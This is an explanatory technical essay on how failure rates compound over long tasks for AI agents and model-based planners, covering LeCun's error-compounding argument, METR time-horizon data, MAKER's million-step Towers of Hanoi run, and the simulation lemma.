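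When failure rates vary between tasks, long successes are more common than they would be if every task had the average rate. When the rate varies between steps within one task, they are less common, though usually only slightly. For example, if 99 steps are certain to succeed and one fails half the time, the average failure rate per step, η, is 0.5%. The chance of completing all 100 steps is 50%, compared with 61% if every step had a 0.5% failure rate.

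Correlated errors have much the same effect as variation between tasks. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get many later steps wrong, while an agent that reads them correctly gets nearly all of them right. Failures then cluster in a few runs, and more runs have none.

Detecting errors can change the picture far more. Suppose that a check catches a share c of failed steps, and that the agent can undo a failed step and try again as often as it likes. A step then ends in an unnoticed failure with probability

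η(1 − c) / (1 − cη)

If η = 1% and a check catches 90% of failures, the chance of an uncaught failure at each step is about 0.1%. The number of steps at which the agent's chance of success falls to half then rises from 69 to nearly 690. If the check catches every failure, the agent never fails the task. The same is true of the robot on the track whenever its goal is to "eventually" reach a place.

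When the number of retries is limited, their value depends on whether the attempts fail independently. One retry after a detected failure reduces η from 1% to 0.01% if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the cause of the first failure persists half the time and makes the retry fail too, η falls only to 0.5%, and the half-way length is 138 steps instead of 6,931.

### The depth at which Theorem 1 is tightest

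Even a perfect robot fails some goals on the track, so to connect the law with the theorem we have to apply it to relative success. If an agent's chance of success, as a share of the best achievable chance, falls as (1 − η)ⁿ, then its regret at depth n is δ = 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ. The error bound of Theorem 1 becomes

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−η)ⁿ) )

As with the robot that kept going left, the denominator first grows with depth and then shrinks. It is largest when n is about 1/η, where the agent has lost some 63% of its best achievable chance. The bound is tightest there, at roughly 2.3√(p(1−p)η), and loosens beyond it. For p = 0.3:

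| Depth (n) | Regret at η = 0.01 | Error bound | Regret at η = 0.001 | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 101 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.068 |
| 301 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.043 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | above 1 | 0.63 | 0.034 |
| 3,001 | above 0.999 | above 1 | 0.95 | 0.053 |

If an agent fails 1% of its sub-goals, the guarantee is never better than about 0.11, however deep its goals are. At a depth of 350, the guarantee is no better than guessing ½. Making the agent ten times as reliable improves the best guarantee only by a factor of about three.

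The claim that deeper goals require better models assumes that δ stays fixed as n grows, so η, the failure rate per sub-goal, must fall roughly as δ/n. For δ = 0.1, the agent can fail about one sub-goal in 1,000 at a depth of 100, and one in 10,000 at a depth of 1,000. An agent that satisfies the theorem's premise at greater depth is therefore more reliable by assumption, and the tighter bound comes from this extra reliability.

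An agent's guarantee can get looser without its information getting worse. For example, a robot that always picks the right side of a bet but fails 1% of the sub-goals that follow would still reveal p as well as a perfect robot does.

### LeCun's argument

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the basic law to them. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that in his slides each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e were one in 10,000, a 1,000-token answer would be right 90% of the time and a 50,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. In posts that the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces,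 LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, but held that only non-autoregressive models could eliminate the problem.

The argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them, as *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) sets out. LeCun's slides mention independence, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, when asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats whether the two assumptions hold as an empirical question, especially for systems that have some way to verify their output. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects to a related step, because text can drift away from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

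These objections seem right to me. Using the token as the unit is also a problem, because few tokens determine whether an answer is correct. A clumsy word usually does no harm, and a model can retract a wrong intermediate result two sentences later. The formula also doesn't supply a value for e. If e halves every few months, the formula implies that the length of task a model can complete doubles just as often. So the useful questions are how low the failure rate is, whether it stays constant over a task, and whether models can repair their errors, all of which people have since measured.

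### Execution when the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All the models except the two smallest, which have four billion parameters each, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had its accuracy fall below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning. A constant failure rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause this drop, which doesn't fit near-perfect accuracy at the start, so the failure rate was rising. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total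 was already wrong.

Accuracy might fall over a long conversation because the length itself makes it harder to process, or because the model is influenced by its own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after an error-free history of 100 turns, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

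Self-conditioning can't make the first mistake happen sooner, because until then the history contains no mistakes. So if one mistake ruins the task, the completion rate is the same with or without it. It matters in tasks that tolerate a few errors or give the agent a chance to recover, because the agent is least reliable when it needs to correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in three benchmarks with more realistic tasks: household tasks in a text simulation, general assistance and online shopping.

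Earlier mistakes don't make every autoregressive model less accurate, though. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because they learned to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or because their earlier reasoning is removed from the history. In models that don't reason first, deleting old turns also reduced the effect, but telling the models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

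In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn, and the experimenters searched for the longest list on which accuracy was at least 80%. The last column shows the result as a constant failure rate, calculated with the basic law. This rate includes only errors that the model didn't correct before answering.

| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied failure rate per step |
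|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without intermediate reasoning, even much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past about six numbers. By LeCun's formula, reasoning should have made the results worse, because it generates many more tokens. But the test is less sequential than it looks, since a model can add a long list in separate blocks and then combine the subtotals. These rates also don't necessarily apply to agents in general, because a real task offers many possible actions and no dictionary.

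### Half-lives on software tasks

The nonprofit METR measures the time horizons of AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fits a curve to each agent's success rate against how long the tasks take humans. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simpler curve fitted about as well. It assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human, which is the basic law with minutes in place of steps. An agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

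The law also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across their models, while the law predicts about three times shorter.

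Human testers deviated from the law more clearly. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, so the law implies about 6% at twelve hours, but it was above 20%. Perhaps humans are better at repairing their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern, and that pooling easy and hard tasks could produce it for AI agents.

In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which success at length t is

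exp( −(t/s)ᵏ )

Here, s sets the scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon, but it greatly changes the horizon at higher success rates. If a model has a 50% horizon of sixteen hours, its 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes under a constant failure rate and less than one minute under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord reports that the curve METR uses gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull fit does, and that we can't tell from the data which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

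METR (2026) estimates that time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Under the half-life model, the failure rate per human-minute halved at the same pace. LeCun allowed for this kind of improvement in his argument but discounted it. The latest estimates are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable because the suite had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do.

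In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful. This is roughly what one would expect if error detection matters as much as the arithmetic suggests. An agent can see that a program has crashed and try again, but it gets no such signal from a poor research design. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a sceptical post from May 2026, likewise attributes much of the recent improvement to code interpreters and verification tools, and fairly adds that success half the time is a low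 standard.

Results on real work are similar, but with lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a human two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If the failure rate were constant, success on the longer tasks should be about the square of success on the shorter ones, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The agents did considerably better than that. But their success also varied widely by type of task, with 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for those that involved writing code for serving models. As in the example with two kinds of task, this variation could by itself make the failure rate appear to fall.

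### Does the failure rate really fall within a task?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't answer this question from a horizon curve alone. If METR's curve is no steeper than a certain limit, which holds for most models, a mixture of tasks that each have a different constant failure rate can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks whose failure rates all rise. Zhao simulated tasks of varied difficulty with constant failure rates, fitted a Weibull curve to single runs, and got a k of 0.53, close to the 0.6 that Ord found persuasive.

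METR's description of its data makes a large spread in difficulty plausible. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR aims to run each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each run of these tasks, only about 3% of the tasks would have the same result all six times.

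Repeated runs can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice equals the chance of succeeding at a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour of a long task is riskier than a fresh first hour, so two one-hour runs are as risky as a single task of less than two hours. If the rate falls, they are as risky as a single task of more than two hours. The comparison still holds when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

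Zhao applied this test to METR's two public releases of run-level data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model showed a clearly falling failure rate in any of the main analyses. For the 20 models in the newer release, the median estimate was that two one-hour runs were about as risky as one 95-minute task, which points to a rising rate. For the five models with the longest horizons in the older release, the confidence intervals excluded a constant or falling rate.

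The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. In the newer release, the same comparison ruled out a constant rate for only three of the five leading models that had enough data. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed humans, the comparison ruled out a constant rate for none of the ten models. Runs that succeed or fail together for an outside reason, such as a broken server, would also make the rate appear to rise. Zhao therefore relied on pairs of runs from different batches, which removes the problem only if the batches share no such cause.

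Even a solid result would have two possible explanations. The agent may get worse as it goes on, or a two-hour task may simply be more than twice as hard as a one-hour task. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't separate these explanations. Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a single task, keeping a running total, and found that the failure rate rose with length for models that answered directly. Their evidence is cleaner, but it comes from a far simpler kind of work.

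For now, (1 − η)ⁿ is a reasonable first approximation for one agent on one kind of task, but it is a poor guide to averages over mixed tasks, and especially to the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) challenges LeCun's second assumption, that errors can't be repaired. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models could solve the puzzle with up to five or six discs, but almost never with more.

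The MAKER system makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call includes the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. Since no call includes the rest of the history, confused reasoning from earlier calls can't build up in the prompt.

This alone isn't nearly enough. The model they used, GPT-4.1 mini, made an error on the order of once in 1,000 moves, and at exactly that rate the chance of a perfect solution would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. MAKER therefore takes a vote on each move. It keeps sampling answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a wrong answer has probability η and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

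1 / ( 1 + (η/(1−η))ᵏ )

For small η, the vote therefore fails with a probability of about ηᵏ. At η = 0.1%, a lead of two votes reduces failures to one in a million steps, which gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of three reduces them to one in a billion and gives a 99.9% chance. Each further vote makes tasks about 1,000 times longer feasible and adds roughly one call per step. The lead only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of calls grows as s log s. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

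The calculation assumes that errors are independent between samples. The experimenters ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. With about ten errors expected in each run, this rules out only a strong correlation. The full puzzle was a better test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but without further safeguards this happened much more often. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, usually because the model got stuck in a loop. MAKER discards overlong and badly formatted answers and samples again, which removed many of these double errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

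When the most common answer for a move is wrong, extra votes only make the failure more certain, and a single such move in a million would have ended the run. The steps also have to be small. If each call covered 1,000 moves, 37% of the answers would be entirely correct, but with 10,000 moves per call only about one in 22,000 would be. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting when a model had to add up a long list in one go.

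The puzzle is also unusually well suited to this method because it was already divided into steps, each step has one correct answer that samples can match exactly, and the prompt included the strategy. A short conventional program solves it immediately. The experiment tests the execution of a known plan and leaves out most of what makes a two-day software project hard.

MAKER is still a good answer to LeCun's conclusion. Meyerson and colleagues accept that success decays exponentially within a single long call, so LeCun's formula still holds for the case it describes. But every call in MAKER went to a small, ordinary autoregressive model. Checking the work at short intervals remedied the problem without requiring a different kind of model.

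Solving the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs instead of five requires a far lower rate of slips, but it doesn't require more precise estimates of the transition probabilities. Each move has only one possible outcome, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1, and for those values the error bound in Theorem 1 is zero at any depth.

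## How much does a planner lose by trusting a wrong model?

The language model that solved the Towers of Hanoi could work out the exact result of every move. Most planners have only estimates of what their actions will do, so the plan that looks best according to those estimates may not be best in reality. How much the planner loses depends on how wrong the estimates are and how many steps of the plan rely on them.

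### The simulation lemma

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the simulation lemma, the standard bound on this loss. The lemma is easiest to state with total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same set of outcomes. When an action has only two possible outcomes, this distance is the error in either probability. If the robot's right command works 30% of the time and the model predicts 30.1%, the distance is 0.001.

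Suppose that a real robot and a simulated one start in the same state and follow the same plan, and that the model's prediction for each step is within ε of the truth in total variation. One can then pair up their random outcomes so that both robots land in the same state with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If they do, they take the same next action from the same state, and the argument repeats. After H steps they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. An event such as "the robot reaches the charger within H steps" can turn out differently for the two robots only if they have separated, so the model's probability for it is wrong by at most

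1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

The model may underestimate the best plan's chance of success by Hε and overestimate the chosen plan's by Hε, so the chosen plan's real chance of success can be up to 2Hε lower than the best plan's.

With a horizon of H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the model's probability for any event is off by at most 0.1, and the planner loses at most 0.2. The exact expression gives bounds of 0.095 and 0.19.

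The loss grows faster if the robot can earn a reward of up to 1 at every step. The probability that the two robots have separated by step t is at most tε, so the expected reward at that step is off by at most tε. Over the whole plan, the error adds up to at most εH(H−1)/2, and the planner can lose up to twice that. In the example, the planner loses at most 9.9 points out of a possible 100. The bound grows as H², but the total possible reward grows with H, so the loss as a share of that total is still at most about Hε. Misjudged rewards do less damage, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. An error in the reward for one step doesn't put the robot in the wrong state for the next.

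Kearns and Singh's original version required far more accuracy. They bounded the error of each transition probability separately and discarded every path that includes a very unlikely transition. For five states, 100 steps and a total payoff of at most 1, their constants allow an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per probability to keep the predicted payoff within 0.1 of the true one. The argument above allows 0.0004, over a million times more.

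*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) improves the bound for discounted rewards by using the overlap between the real and predicted distributions. The older bound keeps counting the same error at every step, even after the real and predicted paths have separated. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the largest possible total is 100. With ε = 0.02, the older bound on the error in the predicted total is 198, which is uninformative because it exceeds that maximum. The newer bound is 66.

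They also show that no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. In their example, a robot stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but its model includes a probability ε per step of moving to a state that gives no reward. The model's error then equals the bound.

The factor of two for planners is nearly attainable as well. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes of 100 steps. One has no risk of breakdown, and the other has a 0.2% risk per step. The model estimates both risks at 0.1% per step, so each estimate is off by 0.001, and the planner has no reason to prefer the safe route. If it takes the risky one, its chance of arriving falls from 100% to 82%.

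### Where the errors are matters

These examples both involve events that are rare or impossible. Errors about common events accumulate much more slowly, because chance variation hides them. If the robot presses its right command 100 times, the model with 30.1% predicts 30.1 successes and the truth is 30, with a standard deviation of 4.6. No event that depends only on those presses can differ in probability by more than about 0.009, a tenth of the general bound. For a probability p that isn't close to 0 or 1, the largest difference is roughly

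0.4ε√( H / (p(1−p)) )

which grows with the square root of the number of presses instead of in proportion to it. A planner should therefore worry more about a 0.1% fault missing from its model than about a 0.1-point error in a command that works 30% of the time.

Where the errors occur also matters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the worst error with the average error over the states and actions that a plan leads to in the model. This helps greatly in judging a single plan, but choosing between plans also requires accuracy about the alternatives. If a robot's model wrongly shows a locked door across the shortest route, the robot will never take that route, even if its model is perfect everywhere it does go.

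### Why this is not Theorem 1 in reverse

Theorem 1 shows that competence implies an accurate model, and the simulation lemma shows the converse. But they use different definitions of competence, so one can't simply chain them together.

The simulation lemma bounds an absolute loss, while regret in Theorem 1 is relative to the best achievable chance. When the robot that believed 31% wrongly chose 31 successes in a row over 98 failures in a row, its regret was 0.91, but the failures had a chance of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, so in absolute terms it lost almost nothing. To turn the lemma's bound into a bound on regret, one has to divide by the best achievable chance V:

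δ ≤ 2Hε / V

A step in Kearns and Singh's proof leads to a better guarantee for unlikely goals. Suppose the model gets every transition probability right to within a fraction Δ of its value. The probability of any particular path of H steps is then right to within a factor of (1 ± Δ)ᴴ, however unlikely the path. A planner that trusts this model has a regret of at most

1 − ( (1−Δ) / (1+Δ) )ᴴ ≈ 2HΔ

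which is 0.18 for H = 100 and Δ = 0.001. But fractional accuracy is hard to achieve for rare transitions. If a fault has a probability of one in a thousand, the model must get it right to within one in a million.

The lemma also measures plan length in time steps, whereas Theorem 1 measures it in sub-goals, and a single "eventually" sub-goal can take any number of steps. If the duration is random, the expected number of steps can replace H in the bound for a single plan, because the two robots have at most a chance ε of separating at each step. The planner still needs some limit on that expected number.

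### Goals without a deadline

Without such a limit, a tiny error can be disastrous, as in the example of the button that works once in a thousand presses but never works in the model.

*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) shows that if the model and the world agree on which transitions are possible, the error in the long-run chance of success shrinks to zero as the error in the probabilities does, even without a deadline. If they disagree about what is possible, an arbitrarily small error can change that chance from 0 to 1. A model that put the button's reliability at one in two thousand, half its true value, would still correctly predict that a robot that keeps pressing it eventually succeeds.

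Even when a model is right about what is possible, small errors in its probabilities can add up to a large error if the process is slow. Suppose that at each step a wandering robot has a 0.2% chance of finding its charger and a 0.1% chance of falling down the stairs. It reaches the charger before falling two times out of three. A model that puts the risk of falling at 0.2% predicts one time out of two. The model is off by only 0.1 percentage points per step, but the robot wanders for 333 steps on average, so the error in its predicted chance of reaching the charger grows to 17 percentage points.

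It may also be impossible to learn a good enough model. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes a starting state with two actions. One has a small chance p of leading to the goal, and the other has the same chance of leading to a dead end. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. An agent that knows which action can lead to the goal is certain to reach it eventually, but one that has only ever stayed in place can only guess. If p is one in a billion, an agent that tries a million times has only a 0.1% chance of seeing either action have an effect. For any number of tries, there is a p small enough that the agent will probably learn nothing.

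Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that an agent can be guaranteed to learn a nearly optimal policy from finite data only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the goal has been achieved. "Eventually" goals don't meet this condition. Richens and colleagues exclude dead ends from their environments, but a goal can still contain one, because the attempt fails if the agent misses a "next" step. This doesn't affect their Theorem 1, which assumes a competent agent and doesn't cover how to train one.

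### Necessary and sufficient accuracy

The table shows the remaining difference between the two directions for presses of a single command. It assumes 10,000 attempts at a transition with p = 0.3, a model that is right about everything else, and a planner that must keep its regret at or below 0.1. Regret exceeds 0.1 on at least one goal if the model's error is above the figure in the second column, and stays within the limit on every goal if the error is below the figures in the last two columns.

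| Goals that the planner must handle | Largest error it can afford | Safe error by the simulation lemma | Safe error by a finer argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable chance of at least ½ | 0.00030 | 0.0000025 | 0.00029 |
| Any best achievable chance | 0.0000044 | no useful figure | 0.0000022 |

For goals with a reasonable chance of success, the simulation lemma requires about 120 times more accuracy than the planner needs, and this factor grows as the square root of the number of attempts, m. The finer argument removes nearly all of this excess by using the fact that errors about common events grow more slowly. For these goals, the necessary and sufficient accuracy both scale as 1/√m, the rate found earlier for counting bets.

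The lemma gives no useful figure for goals whose chance of success may be close to zero, because the highest possible chance of 10,000 failures in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴⁹. The argument from fractional errors still works. The accuracy it requires is within a factor of two of what the planner needs, and both scale as 1/m.

How accurate a model must be for a plan of a given length depends on whether the planner also has to choose well between options that will almost certainly fail. In most practical settings it doesn't, and the slower rate applies, provided that the model isn't missing any rare events that matter.

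### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Total variation is a poor measure when states are positions or angles. If a robot stops at exactly 100 cm and its model predicts exactly 101 cm, the two distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though a centimetre may not matter.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far apart the predicted and true states are instead. (When outcomes are random they use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.) Whether an error grows then depends on the Lipschitz constant K, which is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If the model adds an error of at most Δ at each step, and the error so far is e, the next error is at most Ke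 + Δ. After n steps of a fixed sequence of actions, this gives

error ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

K can be the constant of the real environment or of the model, whichever is smaller. The bound is exact in a simple linear case where the true next state is K times the current one and the model always adds Δ to that.

A cooling cup of coffee is an example of contracting dynamics. Suppose the difference between its temperature and the room's falls by 10% every minute, so K = 0.9, and that each one-minute prediction is 0.1 °C too high. Earlier errors also shrink by 10% every minute, so the prediction is 0.65 °C too high after ten minutes and never more than 1 °C too high, however long the model runs.

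A pole balanced on its end does the opposite. Suppose its tilt grows by 10% at each time step if nobody corrects it, so K = 1.1, and each one-step prediction is off by only 0.001°. The error is 0.016° after 10 steps, 1.2° after 50 and 7.9° after 70. It stays below 1° for 48 steps, and a model ten times as accurate extends this only to 72. Each further tenfold improvement adds about 24 steps. When K is 1, by contrast, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a model ten times as accurate stays within the same error limit for ten times as many steps.

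These calculations fix the actions in advance. A controller that watches the pole and pushes it upright can make the combined system contract, but a poor one can make the divergence worse, because the real and simulated poles then also receive different pushes. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both this effect and errors in a learned reward model in its bound on the total discounted reward. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, K becomes K(1 + L), and the bound applies only if K(1 + L) times the discount factor is below 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the pole fails this condition even if the policy doesn't react to the state at all (L = 0).

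In tests on 525 simulated set-ups that met the condition, the bound always held. It was almost exact in a few cases, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 65. Worst-case bounds on planning are usually like this, in that they correctly limit how large the error can be but are poor predictions of how large it will be.

Asadi and colleagues tested whether limiting K helps in practice. They trained neural-network models of two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, with different limits on the size of the networks' weights. They then trained policies inside each model and tested them in the actual simulator. An intermediate limit produced the best policies. A plausible reason is that a loose limit lets errors grow, while a strict one prevents the model from representing how a pole falls.

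### What accuracy costs in data

To estimate p to within a typical error of ε by counting outcomes, an agent needs about

N = p(1−p) / ε²

observations. For p = 0.3, this is 2,100 observations for an error of 0.01 and 210,000 for an error of 0.001. This is why the data needed grows in proportion to depth for counting bets and with the square of depth for long runs.

At 10,000 attempts, the counting bets required about 2.3 million observations, while someone who relied on the simulation lemma would collect about 34 billion. Tens of billions are needed only if the planner must also handle the nearly hopeless goals. These figures are for one command in one state, and a complete model needs that many for each combination of state and action. Kearns and Singh's original analysis requires even more, with the number of visits to each state growing as at least the fourth power of the horizon.

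In *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved that when the total reward per episode is capped at 1, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon H. The cap ensures that longer tasks don't have higher stakes. Researchers had long suspected that, even with such a cap, long horizons make learning inherently harder.

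This fits the slower growth of errors about common events. To keep the absolute loss fixed, the error must shrink as 1/√H, which requires a number of observations proportional to H. An episode of H steps supplies H observations, so the number of episodes hardly has to grow. The same is true for rare events. An event that never appeared in N observations probably has a chance below about 3/N, so if N grows in proportion to H, the harm it can do over H steps stays limited.

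The result is a poor guide to how much data a planner needs in practice. The number of episodes in Wang and colleagues' bound grows with the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. For the five-position track and a tolerated loss of 0.1, those factors alone come to 50 million episodes. The result also depends on how one measures the loss. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a lower bound that grows as H² when the reward at each step can be as high as 1. In that setting, the maximum total reward grows with H while the tolerated loss stays fixed, so the planner can lose only a shrinking fraction of the total.

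Goals without a deadline have no such saving. *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, with no time limit. Even if the agent can sample any action in any state, the data it needs grows in proportion to the longest time the best policy might take to reach the goal. If some actions have zero cost and no limit on that time is known, no finite amount of data is always enough. After n samples, a zero-cost action that has never moved the agent might still have a 1/n chance per try of reaching the goal, which would make it the best choice, or of leading somewhere costly, which would make it the worst.

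All of this assumes that the agent keeps a separate count for every state and action. Agents in large environments have to generalise with neural networks, which may learn much more slowly. Timor and colleagues trained networks to predict a synthetic environment built from randomly initialised networks, and found that the squared error of the predicted next state fell only as N to the power −0.11, where N is the amount of data. At that rate, halving the unsquared error would take about 300,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for counting.

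## How do planners reach far with imperfect models?

When extra accuracy requires that much data, planners can't get much further by improving their models, so they have to rely on those models less. They can look less far ahead, check the real world more often, model only what affects the goal, or predict in longer steps. All of these methods work, but each has a drawback, usually less foresight or less ability to take on new goals.

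### Planning less far

A planner with an inaccurate model sometimes does better if it ignores the distant future. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explained this as overfitting, in which a planner mistakes chance patterns in its data for real opportunities. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 long plans that each succeed half the time, and its estimates of their success rates have independent errors of about ten percentage points. The best-looking plan will seem to succeed about 82% of the time, so the robot will prefer it to a short plan that it knows succeeds 60% of the time. With only two long plans, the better-looking one would seem to succeed about 56% of the time on average, and the robot would usually choose the short plan, which is the right choice.

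A planner that looks further ahead has more plans to choose from. Jiang and colleagues control how far it looks with the discount factor γ, which sets a planning horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. For a given set of rewards, they count the policies that would be best in at least one possible environment. If γ = 0, there is normally just one, which always takes the largest immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, almost every policy is best in some environment, so model errors can lead the planner to choose from many more wrong policies.

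Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1, the task has an effective horizon of H steps, and the planner looks only h steps ahead. Jiang and colleagues' bound on the reward it loses then simplifies to

loss ≤ (H − h) + 2ch²

where c reflects the sampling error in the model and shrinks as 1/√n when the agent has n observations of each action in each state. The first term accounts for the rewards that the planner ignores, and the second for the harm that model errors can do. The sum is smallest at h = 1/(4c), so a planner with a model ten times as accurate should look about ten times as far ahead.

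The bound is far too loose to use for choosing a horizon. With ten states, two actions and H = 100, an agent using it would plan ten steps ahead only once it had about 11,000 observations of each action in each state, and even then the bound would guarantee only that the loss is at most 95 out of a possible 100.

Experiments support the general pattern, though. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave a planner between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour in each. The best discount factor was below about 0.65 on average, which corresponds to a planning horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. However, each action in these environments can lead to any of a random half of the states. After a few steps the agent could be almost anywhere, whatever it did first, so looking far ahead matters less than it would in a long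 corridor.

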